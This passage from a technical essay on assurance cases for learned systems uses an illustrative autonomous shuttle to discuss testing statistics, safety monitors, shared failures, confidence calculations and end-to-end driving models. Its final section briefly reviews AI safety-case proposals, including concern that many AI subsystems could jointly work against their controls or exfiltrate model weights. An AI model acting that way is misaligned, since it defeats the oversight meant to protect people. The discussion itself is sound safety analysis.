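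If a fleet trial takes 500 days and the developers retrain the network every three months, they will replace every version before its trial ends. The recorded test set is more practical because they can run a new network on it in two weeks, but they have to keep adding recent encounters so that it includes scooters.

Reusing the test set also means the developers could install an inadequate detector that passed by luck. Suppose they test 20 versions, each exactly at the limit of 2.5 failures per million. Each has a 5% chance of passing, and if the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep that chance at 5%, the developers could require 99.75% confidence for each version, but that takes 2.4 million encounters instead of 1.2 million. They also have to keep the details of the failures from the people who train the network, or the test set will gradually become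 development data.

The developers can also run a smaller test that compares the old and new networks on the same recordings. They may find that the new one detects scooter riders but has begun to miss people carrying umbrellas. Bloomfield and colleagues expect such regression testing to show that a retrained model performs at least as well as its predecessor. With a few thousand encounters, it can reveal a large loss in a common situation, but not a change from 2 to 4 failures per million. If the developers cannot test every version enough to show that it meets the limit they have set, they have to retrain less often or make the shuttle depend less on its detector.

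## Recombining the subcases: monitors, shared failures and accumulated doubt

Adding a safety monitor can make the shuttle depend less on its detector. A monitor is a simpler part that checks a complex part at run time and triggers a safe response. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, engineers already use monitors in aircraft, railways and nuclear power plants. They adapted their own design for learned components from F3269-17, an ASTM International standard practice for how to "safely bound" the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions.

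Suppose the shuttle's developers mount a laser scanner above the front bumper. A short conventional program on its own processor measures the distance to the nearest solid object in the shuttle's path and triggers a stop if the object is too close. The program does not need to recognise people, so the developers can specify it fully and check the code against the specification.

The case no longer needs the claim that the detector misses at most 2.5 people per million encounters. Three weaker claims replace it (all the shuttle's figures in this section are illustrative):

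- The detector misses the person in at most 1 encounter in 1,000.
- The monitor misses the person in at most 1 encounter in 1,000.
- When the planner or the monitor orders a stop, the brakes stop the shuttle before it reaches the person.

The side claim is that the detector and the monitor both miss the same person in at most 2.5 encounters per million. This structure, which Bloomfield and colleagues consider unremarkable, greatly reduces the testing each part needs, but it moves most of the difficulty into the side claim. About 3,000 encounters without a failure support a limit of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, whereas the original limit needs about 1.2 million.

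The developers could avoid that side claim by relying on the monitor alone. If the scanner and its program met the limit of 2.5 per million by themselves, the detector could miss everyone without causing a collision. The detector would still help the shuttle slow down gently for people further ahead. But the developers would have to test the monitor in 1.2 million encounters.

### Is a monitor feasible?

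Bloomfield and colleagues ask two questions about any proposed monitor. Is there a safe and useful region of operation that engineers can describe in terms easier to assure than the learned component? Can the system detect that it has left this region and recover?

For the shuttle, the region could be every situation in which no solid object is within stopping distance. If the monitor takes 0.1 seconds to respond and the brakes take 0.3, the shuttle needs 0.4v + v²/5 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. That is 7 metres at full speed. The detector must find a person before the shuttle is within 8 metres of them, so the monitor can still act if the detector fails.

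A fixed boundary of 7 metres would be safe but not very useful, because the shuttle could not leave a bus stop while someone was crossing the road 6 metres ahead. With the formula, the boundary shrinks to 0.6 metres at walking pace. The monitor then depends on an accurate speed reading, which needs its own claim.

The question about recovery is harder to answer when a child steps out from between parked cars 4 metres ahead. Even if the scanner detects the child at once, the shuttle travels 2 metres before it starts to brake and hits the child at about 3.9 metres per second. The developers can prevent this by limiting the shuttle to 3 metres per second beside parked cars, since it can then stop within 3 metres.

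Besides an emergency stop, Bloomfield and colleagues mention recovering by switching to other sensors or moving to a position of minimum risk. If all the sensors fail, they suggest an "eyes closed" strategy, which could be as simple as slowing down and stopping. This is easier to justify for a slow shuttle than for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, but the developers still have to test it. When Bloomfield and colleagues connected their experimental golf buggy to a simulator, they found an undocumented feature that brought it to a complete halt instead of letting it slow down under control.

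### Environment, health and behaviour guards

A monitor can contain several checks, or guards. Bloomfield and colleagues describe three kinds.

| Guard | What it checks | Example in the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether conditions are ones in which the learned component performs badly | A fog sensor limits the shuttle to walking pace in thick fog. |
| Health | The component's internal state, including its use of resources and its results on simple tasks | At each stop, the detector has to find a painted figure whose position the developers know. |
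| Behaviour | Whether the component's inputs and outputs break a fixed rule | A person 9 metres ahead in one image cannot be 3 metres ahead in the next. |

All three guards could miss the problem when a man in dark green stands in front of a hedge, because the weather is fine, the computer is working normally, and a series of images without a person breaks no rule. The laser scanner may still detect him because it measures the street separately. An environment guard is also limited to weaknesses that the developers have already discovered.

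In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) combine such checks into an estimate of confidence in a self-parking car's object detector, which changes during the journey. They use a hazard analysis to identify measurable conditions that could contribute to an accident, such as fog, lighting and speed, and enter these in a Bayesian network, a model that connects uncertain events through conditional probabilities. The network also includes how well the training data cover the conditions and how much the detector's output varies when random parts of the detector are switched off. If it starts to rain, the new measurement changes the estimated probability that the detector is working safely.

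Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use simulated journeys to refine the limits within which the car may operate. Someone has to review the result, because two rules in their published example conflict. For the same lighting, visibility and sun angle, one rule places the car outside its limits at any speed above 43.79 km/h, while the other places it inside them above 56.64 km/h if there is little or no rain. At 60 km/h on a dry day, a guard that used both rules would classify the car as both inside and outside its limits. This may be just a mistake in the example. But the implementation is a proof of concept, and its initial probabilities come from experts, so developers would need to compare its estimates with real failures before using them to control a vehicle.

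### Eleven in a million

If the detector and the monitor miss people independently, the chance that both miss the same person is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. This is within the limit of 2.5.

Suppose that 1% of the detector's misses have a cause that also makes the monitor fail. For example, matt black clothing at dusk may reflect too little visible light for the camera and too little laser light for the scanner. In a million encounters, the detector misses 1,000 people. The monitor also misses the 10 whose misses have the shared cause and, by coincidence, about 1 of the other 990. The total is 11 per million, over four times the limit. At two encounters an hour, that is 22 collisions in a million hours, which is more than the 20 allowed for the whole shuttle.

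Eliminating the scanner's coincidental misses would barely help, because the 10 shared failures would remain. To stay within the limit, the developers have to ensure that shared causes account for less than about 0.15% of the detector's misses.

Experiments with conventional software suggest that assuming a 1% shared cause is not too pessimistic. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a NASA-funded experiment with missile detection programs and a study of a programming competition with thousands of entrants, and conclude that using two different programs makes failure 10 to 100 times less likely on average. One explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, so separate teams make similar mistakes. In the shuttle, independence would make failure 1,000 times less likely, but a 1% shared cause reduces the improvement to about 90 times. If the improvement were only tenfold, the detector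 and monitor would both miss 100 people per million.

The programs in those experiments had the same task, whereas the shuttle's detector and monitor work on different principles, so the shuttle may do better. But thick fog or mud on the front of the vehicle could affect both sensors. The failure of a shared power supply could also disable both, even though the monitor has its own processor. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of the 2003 North American blackout, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones.

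In their 2021 monitor template, Bloomfield and colleagues incorporate defeaters by expanding the side claim that justifies the combination of guards. A shared cause of failure also belongs in that side claim, because it can make the combination unsafe while every claim about an individual part remains true. If the developers only suspect that black clothing causes both sensors to fail, they have an undercutting defeater. If trials show that the joint failure rate is above the limit, they have a rebutting defeater and have to change the design or the claim.

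### Finding the shared failures

The developers cannot find shared failures just by comparing the detector with the monitor, because the two agree when both miss someone. They need another record of who was in the road, such as labels that people add while watching recordings from an additional camera.

They also need many encounters. To meet the joint limit, the monitor may miss at most 0.25% of the people whom the detector misses. To be 95% confident of this, the developers need about 1,200 detector misses, and the monitor must find the person every time. At one miss per 1,000 encounters, a random sample would have to contain 1.2 million encounters, so using the monitor would not reduce the amount of testing. Searching for difficult cases, such as black coats at dusk, takes less time, but the developers then have to estimate how often each kind of case occurs on the route, and they may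 overlook a kind.

Retraining the detector can also change which failures the two parts share. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a neural network that separated normal computer traffic from attacks. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously classified correctly. They point out that a camera network that compensates for a weakness in a laser scanner might stop doing so after retraining. They did not study whether this happens in vehicles and had no evidence to rule it out.

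Suppose retraining halves the shuttle detector's misses to 500 per million, but 4% of them now have a cause that also defeats the monitor. That shared cause alone accounts for 20 joint misses per million, twice as many as before, so the shuttle is more dangerous even though its detector has improved. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore advise engineers to base their estimates of shared failure on experimental data where possible, and to weigh the benefits of diverse parts against the added complexity and the new opportunities for attackers.

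### Failure rates and doubt

A rate of 11 in a million describes how often something happens in the street. An assurance case also needs to state how confident its authors are that its claims are true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, illustrate the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sunshine, and such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20. The 95% confidence is in the forecasting process and its reasoning, and is separate from the forecast.

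Similarly, the shuttle's developers might have 17% doubt about the claim that at most 2.5 encounters per million end in failure. This doesn't mean that the shuttle fails in 17% of encounters. If the claim is false, the true rate could be 3 per million or 3,000 per million.

Whoever decides whether to run the shuttle needs to know both the doubt and how high the failure rate could be. Suppose the developers can also justify believing that the rate is at most 25 per million even if the claim is false. Their expected rate is then at most 0.83 × 2.5 + 0.17 × 25, or about 6.3 failures per million. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, suggest a similar approach for engineers who are 90% confident that a system reaches a demanding safety level. With further modelling, the engineers might become 99% confident that it reaches the level below, and make a conservative assumption about the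 remaining 1%.

### Adding up the doubt

The grid for the detector's case holds 14 claims, including one for each of the two empty cells that the attribute does not apply there. Splitting by architecture first adds 3 side claims, and splitting by attribute first adds 8. If the doubt about each claim, including the side claims, is at most 1%, the total doubt is at most 17% with architecture first and at most 22% with attribute first.

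As with the components' shares of the collision limit, these sums are upper limits, because any overlap between the doubts only reduces the total:

total doubt ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

where dᵢ is the doubt about claim i. Barrett and colleagues state that the sum is exact when the doubts are independent, but this is a mistake. It is exact only when no two of the claims can be false together. For independent doubts, the total is 1 − 0.99¹⁷, or 15.7%, with 17 claims and 19.8% with 22.

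The sum is far too pessimistic when most of the doubts share a cause. Suppose the developers' main concern is that a faulty version record led them to test the wrong network and the wrong computer. Nearly all the claims are well supported if the record is right and lose their support together if it is wrong, so the total doubt could be close to 1%. A shared cause therefore makes a broken argument less likely, because one false claim is enough to break it, but makes a collision more likely, because both the detector and the monitor have to fail.

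The sum can also be too pessimistic because a shuttle may be safe even if one claim in its case is false. For example, the detector may find every pedestrian even when depot staff cannot check its version.

However, the limit is only as accurate as the figures used to calculate it. If the doubt about each of the 17 claims is really 3%, the total could be as high as 51%. The totals also don't show that splitting by architecture first is better, because they assume that all side claims are equally doubtful. If the doubt is 3% for each of the 3 broad side claims and still 1% for each cell claim, the limit is 23%, slightly more than for the other order.

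### Can anyone be 99.7% sure?

Barrett and colleagues did this kind of calculation for a small part of a case about the misuse of advanced AI models in cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in that part's conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. The shuttle's developers, with 17 claims, would need about 99.7% confidence in each.

Such a figure would be hard to justify. Developers may have thousands of measurements to support a claim about brake pressure, but they rely on expert opinion for the claim that the requirements on the detector are complete. Few people could explain why they are 99.7% sure of something rather than 99%. Barrett and colleagues expect confidence at this level to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, though they note that the results might improve if several different arguments supported the same claim.

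They also replaced the experts with language models in a version of the Delphi method, which combines expert judgements. This makes the estimates easier for other people to reproduce and inspect. But the models may have learned from much of the same text, so their agreement could have a shared cause too.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published proposals for calculating confidence and, by altering the inventors' own examples, found that every one could produce implausible results. A simpler method is to count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes writing the score as x|y, where y is the number of defeaters and x is the number resolved. The score does not show how serious the unresolved defeaters are. In a case that scores 9|10, the remaining defeater might be a missing signature or a detector that cannot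 recognise wheelchairs.

### Assurance 2.0

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby first assess whether the argument is sound, and only then how confident anyone should be in it, rather than making a single number the main result. They want every reasoning step to be deductive, meaning that the subclaims and the side claim guarantee the claim above them. In the shuttle's case, low miss rates for the detector and monitor do not guarantee a low joint rate. Adding the side claim about shared failures makes the step deductive and lets reviewers see what evidence is missing. Until such evidence is available, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest leaving an unsupported side claim in the case as a reminder of the gap.

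Evidence cannot guarantee a claim in the same way, so they ask how well it distinguishes the claim from its opposite. One measure they recommend is

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)),

where P(e | c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | ¬c) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the monitor finds everyone in 100 encounters. This has a 90% chance of happening if the monitor misses 1 person in 1,000, and an 82% chance if it misses 1 in 500. The measure is only 0.05, so the trial hardly helps to tell the two monitors apart. With 3,000 encounters, it rises to about 0.9. In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to make this comparison informally, with ratings such as low, medium and high.

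The people writing a case also have to search for defeaters, and may ask another team to write a countercase arguing that the shuttle is unsafe. The countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed. The search ends when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion, and the only doubts left are smaller ones that the writers have accepted.

This avoids claims to be 99.7% sure, but someone still has to judge which doubts are small. Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of the risk from each remaining doubt but apparently provides no method for it. They add that developers who cannot predict a new kind of harm may rely on monitoring after deployment, but if the developers doubt that the monitoring will detect the harm, they cannot easily assess the risk from that doubt either. The shuttle's developers would face this problem if they relied on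 the operator to notice new kinds of vehicle in the street.

Many small doubts can also add up, even when each seems acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that between 15 and 25 claims rated "high" might together justify only "medium" confidence in the top claim. By that rule, the detector's case would rate "medium" with either 17 or 22 claims. This result is rougher than 83% or 78%, but it doesn't imply that the developers can measure a difference of five percentage points.

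Some later work has focused on tools. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses a reasoning engine called s(CASP) to analyse the content of Assurance 2.0 cases. It also describes "theories", reusable templates that authors can adapt as parts of a case. The shuttle's developers could use a theory of sound testing, for example, as a reminder to show that they tested the installed version of the network. Someone would still have to inspect the vehicle to check that they did.

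### A quantified case: keeping an aircraft on the runway

Confidence is easier to measure when the claim concerns something engineers can observe repeatedly. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) studies an unmanned aircraft that taxis autonomously along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from images from a camera on the wing, and a conventional controller steers. The claim is that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline.

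Asaadi and colleagues built a separate probabilistic model of the aircraft's position. It combines the camera image, the network's estimates, the aircraft's previous position and a check for unusual images, and also predicts the position about two seconds ahead. In one simulated test, the model gave a probability of about 95% that the aircraft was within 2 metres of the centreline. This figure describes the aircraft's position at one moment and assumes that the model is right, so it does not measure confidence in the assurance case.

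They then compared the model's judgements with the aircraft's true position in the simulator. The most striking result came from a network trained in clear weather and tested under an overcast sky. When the aircraft was more than 2 metres from the centreline, the network's own estimate showed this only 1% of the time, while the model detected it 99% of the time. But the model also gave a false alarm 20% of the time when the aircraft was within the limit. With a different network, trained on afternoon images and tested in the morning, the model made no errors in any of the three test conditions.

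If the model puts the probability of being more than 2 metres from the centreline at 30% or higher, the claim no longer holds, and the aircraft can slow down or stop. Asaadi and colleagues chose this threshold with their industrial partners to limit the risk of leaving the runway without stopping too often. An aircraft 2 metres from the centreline is usually still on the runway, but a 30% threshold would be far too high for a shuttle that might hit someone.

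Asaadi and colleagues argue that earlier attempts to quantify confidence were hard to validate because they started from the structure of the argument and relied on subjective data. Their own estimates can be checked directly, at least in a simulator, but they say the validation was not exhaustive, and they had yet to show that the model's software was reliable. The model also uses the same camera as the network it checks, so a dirty lens could cause errors in both unless the check for unusual images detects the dirt.

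## When one learned model does the whole driving task

Until now the detector has been the shuttle's only learned part, and the planner has been ordinary code that counts the detector's marks. Suppose the developers replace both with one neural network, which takes camera images and produces a trajectory: the positions the shuttle should pass through over the next few seconds. Engineers call a model like this end-to-end. The developers train it on examples of good driving, and nobody decides which part of the network should find people. (The shuttle's figures in this section are again illustrative.)

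An architectural split needs parts with separate specifications, and a single network has replaced two of the shuttle's four parts. The claim that the detector marks a person in at least two of any three images no longer applies, because the network doesn't mark people. Some of its internal values probably encode whether someone is standing ahead, but nobody has specified which ones, and retraining may change them. The camera and the brakes still have their own claims, but the network between them is specified only to drive safely along the route, which is almost the same claim the developers wanted to divide.

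Companies have reasons to accept this. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that end-to-end systems are typically simpler than modular ones and have fewer components. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that the company used to prefer separate modules because they were much easier to debug. Tesla gave them up after finding human values very hard to write into code.

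### From camera to waypoints

SimLingo is a research model from the British driving-software company Wayve and the University of Tübingen. It is a vision-language-action model, meaning that it takes images and text and produces both text and driving actions. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SimLingo*, describe how it works:

1. The model receives a camera image, the vehicle's speed, directions such as "turn left" and a text prompt that sets its task.
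2. An image encoder converts the picture into numbers, which a small language model processes together with the text.
3. The language model writes a short commentary, word by word, on what the vehicle should do next and why.
4. It then produces two sets of waypoints. One gives the vehicle's position every quarter of a second, and the other gives a point on its path every metre.
5. Two conventional feedback controllers use the waypoints to set the acceleration and the steering.

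SimLingo has driven only in CARLA, a simulator. It succeeded on 67% of the 220 routes in a benchmark, each about 150 metres long, compared with 33% for the best earlier model as published.

Renz and colleagues also trained the model to respond to instructions. A marker in the prompt selects one of two modes. In the first, the model plans a trajectory for any instruction, even one to drive into an obstacle, but the trajectory is not executed. In the second, it has to refuse unsafe instructions. In the first mode, the model followed 73% of the test instructions, while a version trained only on the simulator's standard commands followed less than 30%.

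### A safety case for SimLingo

A passenger who can give a car instructions can tell it to reverse while someone is standing behind it. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) wrote a safety case for SimLingo with this kind of hazard in mind. They began with a standard automotive hazard analysis. They listed the system's functions, considered how each might fail in each driving situation, rated the resulting hazards by severity, likelihood and controllability, and set a safety goal for every top-priority hazard. They also added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the vehicle carries out a harmless instruction. Without these, a car that refused every instruction would appear safe.

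The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The claim's stated context includes the CARLA simulator, a camera as the sensor, and other vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. Yu and colleagues divide the claim as follows.

| Claim being divided | Subclaims | Kind of split |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo is sufficiently safe. | It processes the camera's information properly, reaches its destination, comments on the driving situation, aligns its actions and handles instructions safely. | By function |
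| It handles instructions safely. | It rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. | By kind of instruction |
| It rejects (or accepts) them. | It does so at intersections and while changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, holding its speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing. | By driving situation |

None of these steps divides the system into parts. The claim about the camera comes closest, but it concerns what the whole system does with the images. The steps don't split the case by attribute either, and neither security nor availability is among the functions. Hazards enter the case mainly through the analysis that supplies the claims.

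The method supports each claim at the bottom with a suitable item of evidence from the system's documentation. Yu and colleagues describe no new driving tests, so the case probably depends on existing results. Those results are good for a research model but weak support for the top claim. SimLingo failed on a third of the short routes. The 73% is how often it followed instructions in the mode that permits dangerous ones, so it is not evidence that the model refuses dangerous instructions in the other mode. The published procedure also has no step for a claim that the documentation cannot support, although Yu and colleagues expect safety engineers to see from the claims what is still missing.

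The first step has a larger gap, because none of the listed functions is to avoid collisions. If a child runs into the road when no passenger has said anything, the vehicle has no instruction to accept or reject, and it could hit the child and still reach its destination. The hazard analysis may supply a claim about this further down, but the first step would still need a side claim that the functions together amount to safety.

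The split by situation also needs an argument that it is complete. Yu and colleagues describe their nine situations as common ones and do not argue that the list is complete. It covers nearly every way a car can move, but not the weather or who is in the road. The prompt controls whether the model obeys dangerous instructions, so a real vehicle would also need a security claim that nobody can set the model to obey them while the vehicle is in service.

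Yu and colleagues leave several subjects to future work, including ambiguous or hostile instructions, inconsistent perception and uncertainty. Ambiguity may be the hardest of these to fit into their structure, because the case sorts instructions into safe and dangerous ones, and an instruction such as "Go now" at a junction can switch between the two within half a second.

### By attribute or by driving situation

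The shuttle's developers can still split the claim about their network by attribute, because this doesn't require dividing the network itself, but the evidence is difficult to get. The detector and the planner were each allowed 5 collisions in a million hours, so the network that replaces them may cause 10 in the same period. At two encounters an hour, this limit is 5 failures per million encounters. To show with 95% confidence that the network meets it, the developers need about 600,000 encounters without a failure.

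That is half as many as the detector needed, but the detector's trial could use recordings. A driving model affects what the camera sees next. If the network would have steered half a metre to the left, the recording no longer shows what the camera would have seen. Renz and colleagues point out that there is no evidence that results on fixed recordings carry over to driving. The trial therefore has to take place on the road or in a simulator. On the road, 100 shuttles running 12 hours a day would need 250 days. A simulator is faster, but the developers must show that it is realistic enough.

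A split by driving situation also works without knowledge of the network's internals. The author divides the operational design domain (the conditions in which the shuttle is meant to run) into situations, such as leaving a stop, crossing a junction or passing parked cars in the rain, and makes a claim for each. The side claim is that the situations cover the whole domain, including the transitions between them.

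For this purpose, the situations should describe the street, not the vehicle's behaviour. Yu and colleagues list manoeuvres, which suits their subject because a passenger speaks while the car is already carrying out a manoeuvre. But a shuttle that fails to stop for a pedestrian is holding its speed, so an engineer who looked for the failure among the shuttle's stops would miss it.

The situations are also less independent of each other than components are. When the developers replace the brake pump, they can usually keep their test results for the detector. But if they retrain the end-to-end network to pull away from stops more smoothly, it may also behave differently at crossings, because it uses the same weights for both. Every branch of the case then needs new evidence, so splitting by situation makes the argument easier to read but doesn't reduce the work after a change.

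### What stays outside the model

An end-to-end model still runs on a computer, so developers can divide its assurance case into platform and algorithm. The learned function f now turns images, speed and directions into a trajectory. In the platform subcase, developers have to show that the shuttle's computer produces the same trajectory as f, within a tolerance and in time.

Both claims are harder to support than they were for the detector. A difference of a few centimetres in one trajectory moves the shuttle slightly, which changes the next image and may change the next trajectory. The developers therefore have to compare the workstation and the shuttle's computer over whole journeys as well as image by image. Timing becomes less predictable if the model writes a commentary before it produces waypoints, as SimLingo does, because the time needed depends on the commentary's length. The model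 has to meet the time limit even when it writes the longest commentary it can.

The controllers that carry out the trajectory are also separate, conventional parts with their own specifications. When Renz and colleagues retrained an older driving model on their own data, it succeeded on 19% of the benchmark routes, and adjusting its controller raised that to 38%. A claim about the trajectories alone therefore gives little information about how the vehicle will drive, and the side claim that joins the network and controllers needs trials with the controllers that the vehicle will use.

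An outer monitor restores the clearest boundary. The shuttle's laser scanner and its short program check for obstacles in the same way whether or not the model contains a detector. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) states that practical systems will probably need something of this kind. It also reports that the public evidence for end-to-end driving consists mostly of benchmark results, with few formal guarantees.

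How much a monitor helps depends on how often it catches the model's failures. *Argus* (2025) presents a framework that watches an end-to-end system for hazards and takes over when necessary, and reports that the framework prevented 64% of safety violations in tests. If the shuttle's network failed in 1 encounter in 1,000 and a monitor caught 64% of those failures, about 360 failures per million encounters would remain, some 70 times the limit of 5. The comparison is rough, because a violation in those tests is not the same as a collision with the shuttle, but it shows that an assurance case has to establish that the monitor catches enough failures, not just that there is one.

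### Intermediate outputs as components

Many end-to-end models produce other outputs besides a trajectory, such as boxes around the people in an image. It is tempting to treat the boxes as the work of a detector and bring back the architectural split. Whether this is legitimate depends on how the model computes its trajectory. Let h(x) be the network's internal values for an image x, let m(x) be the boxes it derives from them, and let a(x) be the trajectory. Two simple designs are:

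- a(x) = A(m(x)): the model computes the trajectory from the boxes alone.
- a(x) = A(h(x)): the model computes the trajectory from the internal values, without using the boxes.

If the model computes the trajectory from the bounding boxes alone, the network contains a detector and a planner, and the developers can write a claim for each. But a model that doesn't use the boxes could output a trajectory that passes through one of them, even if every box is correct.

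The case therefore needs two claims: that the boxes include every person in the shuttle's path, within the permitted miss rate, and that the trajectory stops short of anyone a box shows there. Tests in which both outputs are right give limited support for the second claim, because the network may get the boxes and the trajectory right separately in familiar scenes, then get only one of them right in a strange scene. To show that the trajectory depends on the boxes, the developers have to change the boxes without changing the image, for example by deleting the box around a person or adding one on an empty road, and see whether the trajectory changes. If the model never uses the boxes, the developers can't run this experiment, and only the test record supports the second claim.

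SimLingo's commentary raises the same question. Renz and colleagues warn that a model's commentary may report a red light while its actions make the vehicle accelerate. SimLingo produces its waypoints after the commentary and can use it, but the researchers found that this brought no statistically significant improvement in driving. A version trained without language tasks had almost the same driving score, 84.7 against 85.1. These results give an assurance case author no reason to treat the commentary as a component that contributes to the driving, although similar average scores do not prove that the waypoints are independent of it.

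The experiments with instructions are better evidence of a link between language and action, because the image stays the same while the instruction changes. But the instruction comes from outside the model, while the model generates the commentary itself. A more direct test would replace the commentary with "the road is clear" while a person stands ahead. If the vehicle drives on, its action depends on the commentary, and a false commentary is a hazard. If it stops, the commentary did not control the decision, and the assurance case should not cite it as the reason for stopping.

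Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design. The parts of its model are trained together and exchange embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meanings the network has learned. The model also produces structured outputs, including objects and road elements, which Waymo uses to validate safety while the vehicle is driving.

For the shuttle, such a design would offer a way around the problem of dependence. The developers would regain a component with a specification, a short conventional program that could compare each trajectory with the list of people and order a stop if they conflict. The vehicle would then stop for everyone on the list, however the network arrived at its trajectory. The program cannot protect anyone missing from the list, so the developers would still need the claim about missed people and all the testing it requires.

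The embeddings remain harder to handle because their numbers have no fixed meaning, so nobody can write a contract for them in words. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites work that instead uses data to define the interfaces between learned parts. It also predicts that current modular assurance will reach its limits in fully autonomous vehicles because of circular reasoning, in which two parts' guarantees each assume the other.

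### How developers describe their own cases

Waymo's general approach, set out in *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023), is that a safety case should also justify the deployment criteria and show that the evaluation methods are credible. In August 2026, Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told the news outlet Axios that "pure end-to-end systems" could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale on which it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has tried such systems, so its view is informed, but it also competes with companies building them, including Tesla, Wayve and Waabi.

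Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, accepts that more data will not be enough. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he says that the architecture must also be functionally safe and allow a "robust behavioral safety case", while remaining end-to-end. In the car industry, functional safety concerns malfunctions in electronics and software. Functional safety and the behavioral safety case therefore correspond roughly to a platform subcase and an algorithm subcase, though he does not use those terms.

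A more detailed structure comes from the University of Warwick, with one co-author from Wayve. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, move from a claim about safety to one about requirements, as Adelard's templates do. They then divide the case by the developers' work instead of by the vehicle:

- The first level has three phases: requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment.
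- The second level divides these phases into 15 stages, such as designing test cases or handling incidents.
- The third level considers six factors in each stage: the people, tools, methods, materials, organisational environment and measurements.

This makes 90 subcases, and none of them requires looking inside the network. For the shuttle, the stage of designing test cases would need claims that competent people wrote the scenarios and that they used a suitable simulator. The scenarios would count as material.

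Chen and colleagues regard the six factors as exhaustive because any process involves people who use tools and methods, under an organisation's policies, to turn one set of materials into another. This is a fair argument that the list covers what can go wrong in a process, but it does not make the list of hazards on the street complete. Most of the 90 subcases could be sound while the network still missed people at dusk. Having so many subcases is also a problem, since 1% doubt about each could add up to 90% doubt about the vehicle.

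The product also affects what the case has to cover. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, describes robotaxi trials with Uber from 2026 and consumer cars from 2027, starting with "hands-off" driving. A driver who has to supervise the car acts as an outer monitor, and the case can include a claim about how reliably drivers intervene. A robotaxi without a driver needs something else to do this monitoring.

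### Two proposals for general AI systems

People who write safety cases for large language models and AI agents face the same difficulty, because nobody has specified the parts of those networks either. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) starts with the claim that a deployment of AI systems will not cause a catastrophe. Because this claim is too abstract to analyse, the paper first divides it by unacceptable outcome, such as a model's weights leaving the developer's servers. It then divides the deployment into subsystems, which are small groups of models, other software and people, such as one copy of GPT-4 with the programs that monitor its outputs.

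This is an architectural split whose smallest parts are whole models. Clymer and colleagues choose it because developers can test what one subsystem can do, but could hardly train a thousand of them to work together against their controls as a test. They assess the risk from each subsystem acting alone and then, in a separate step, the risk from subsystems in combination. For instance, controls that would catch a single misbehaving system might fail if hundreds misbehaved at once. The separate step serves the same purpose as the side claim about interactions, though Clymer and colleagues concede that standard tests may be impractical for so many subsystems.

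Lee and colleagues have less confidence in splitting the case by the system's design. They argue that an AI model can acquire abilities that no requirement mentions, so an author who breaks the specification into parts may miss them. Their template still permits an argument by layers, such as data, model and governance, where developers designed those layers. Their worked example, however, treats the system as a whole and compares it with the one it replaces. In the example, a language model replaces one of the two human reviewers who assess tenders at a government office. The top claim is that the new arrangement is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

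This is in effect an attribute split that uses a comparison instead of an absolute limit. Lee and colleagues chose a comparison because nobody knows the correct score for a tender. In a trial with 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the model and 3.0% with two people. The result supports the reliability claim if consistency is a good measure of reliability. Fairness needs separate evidence, because two reviewers can agree on every tender and still treat the same bidder unfairly each time.
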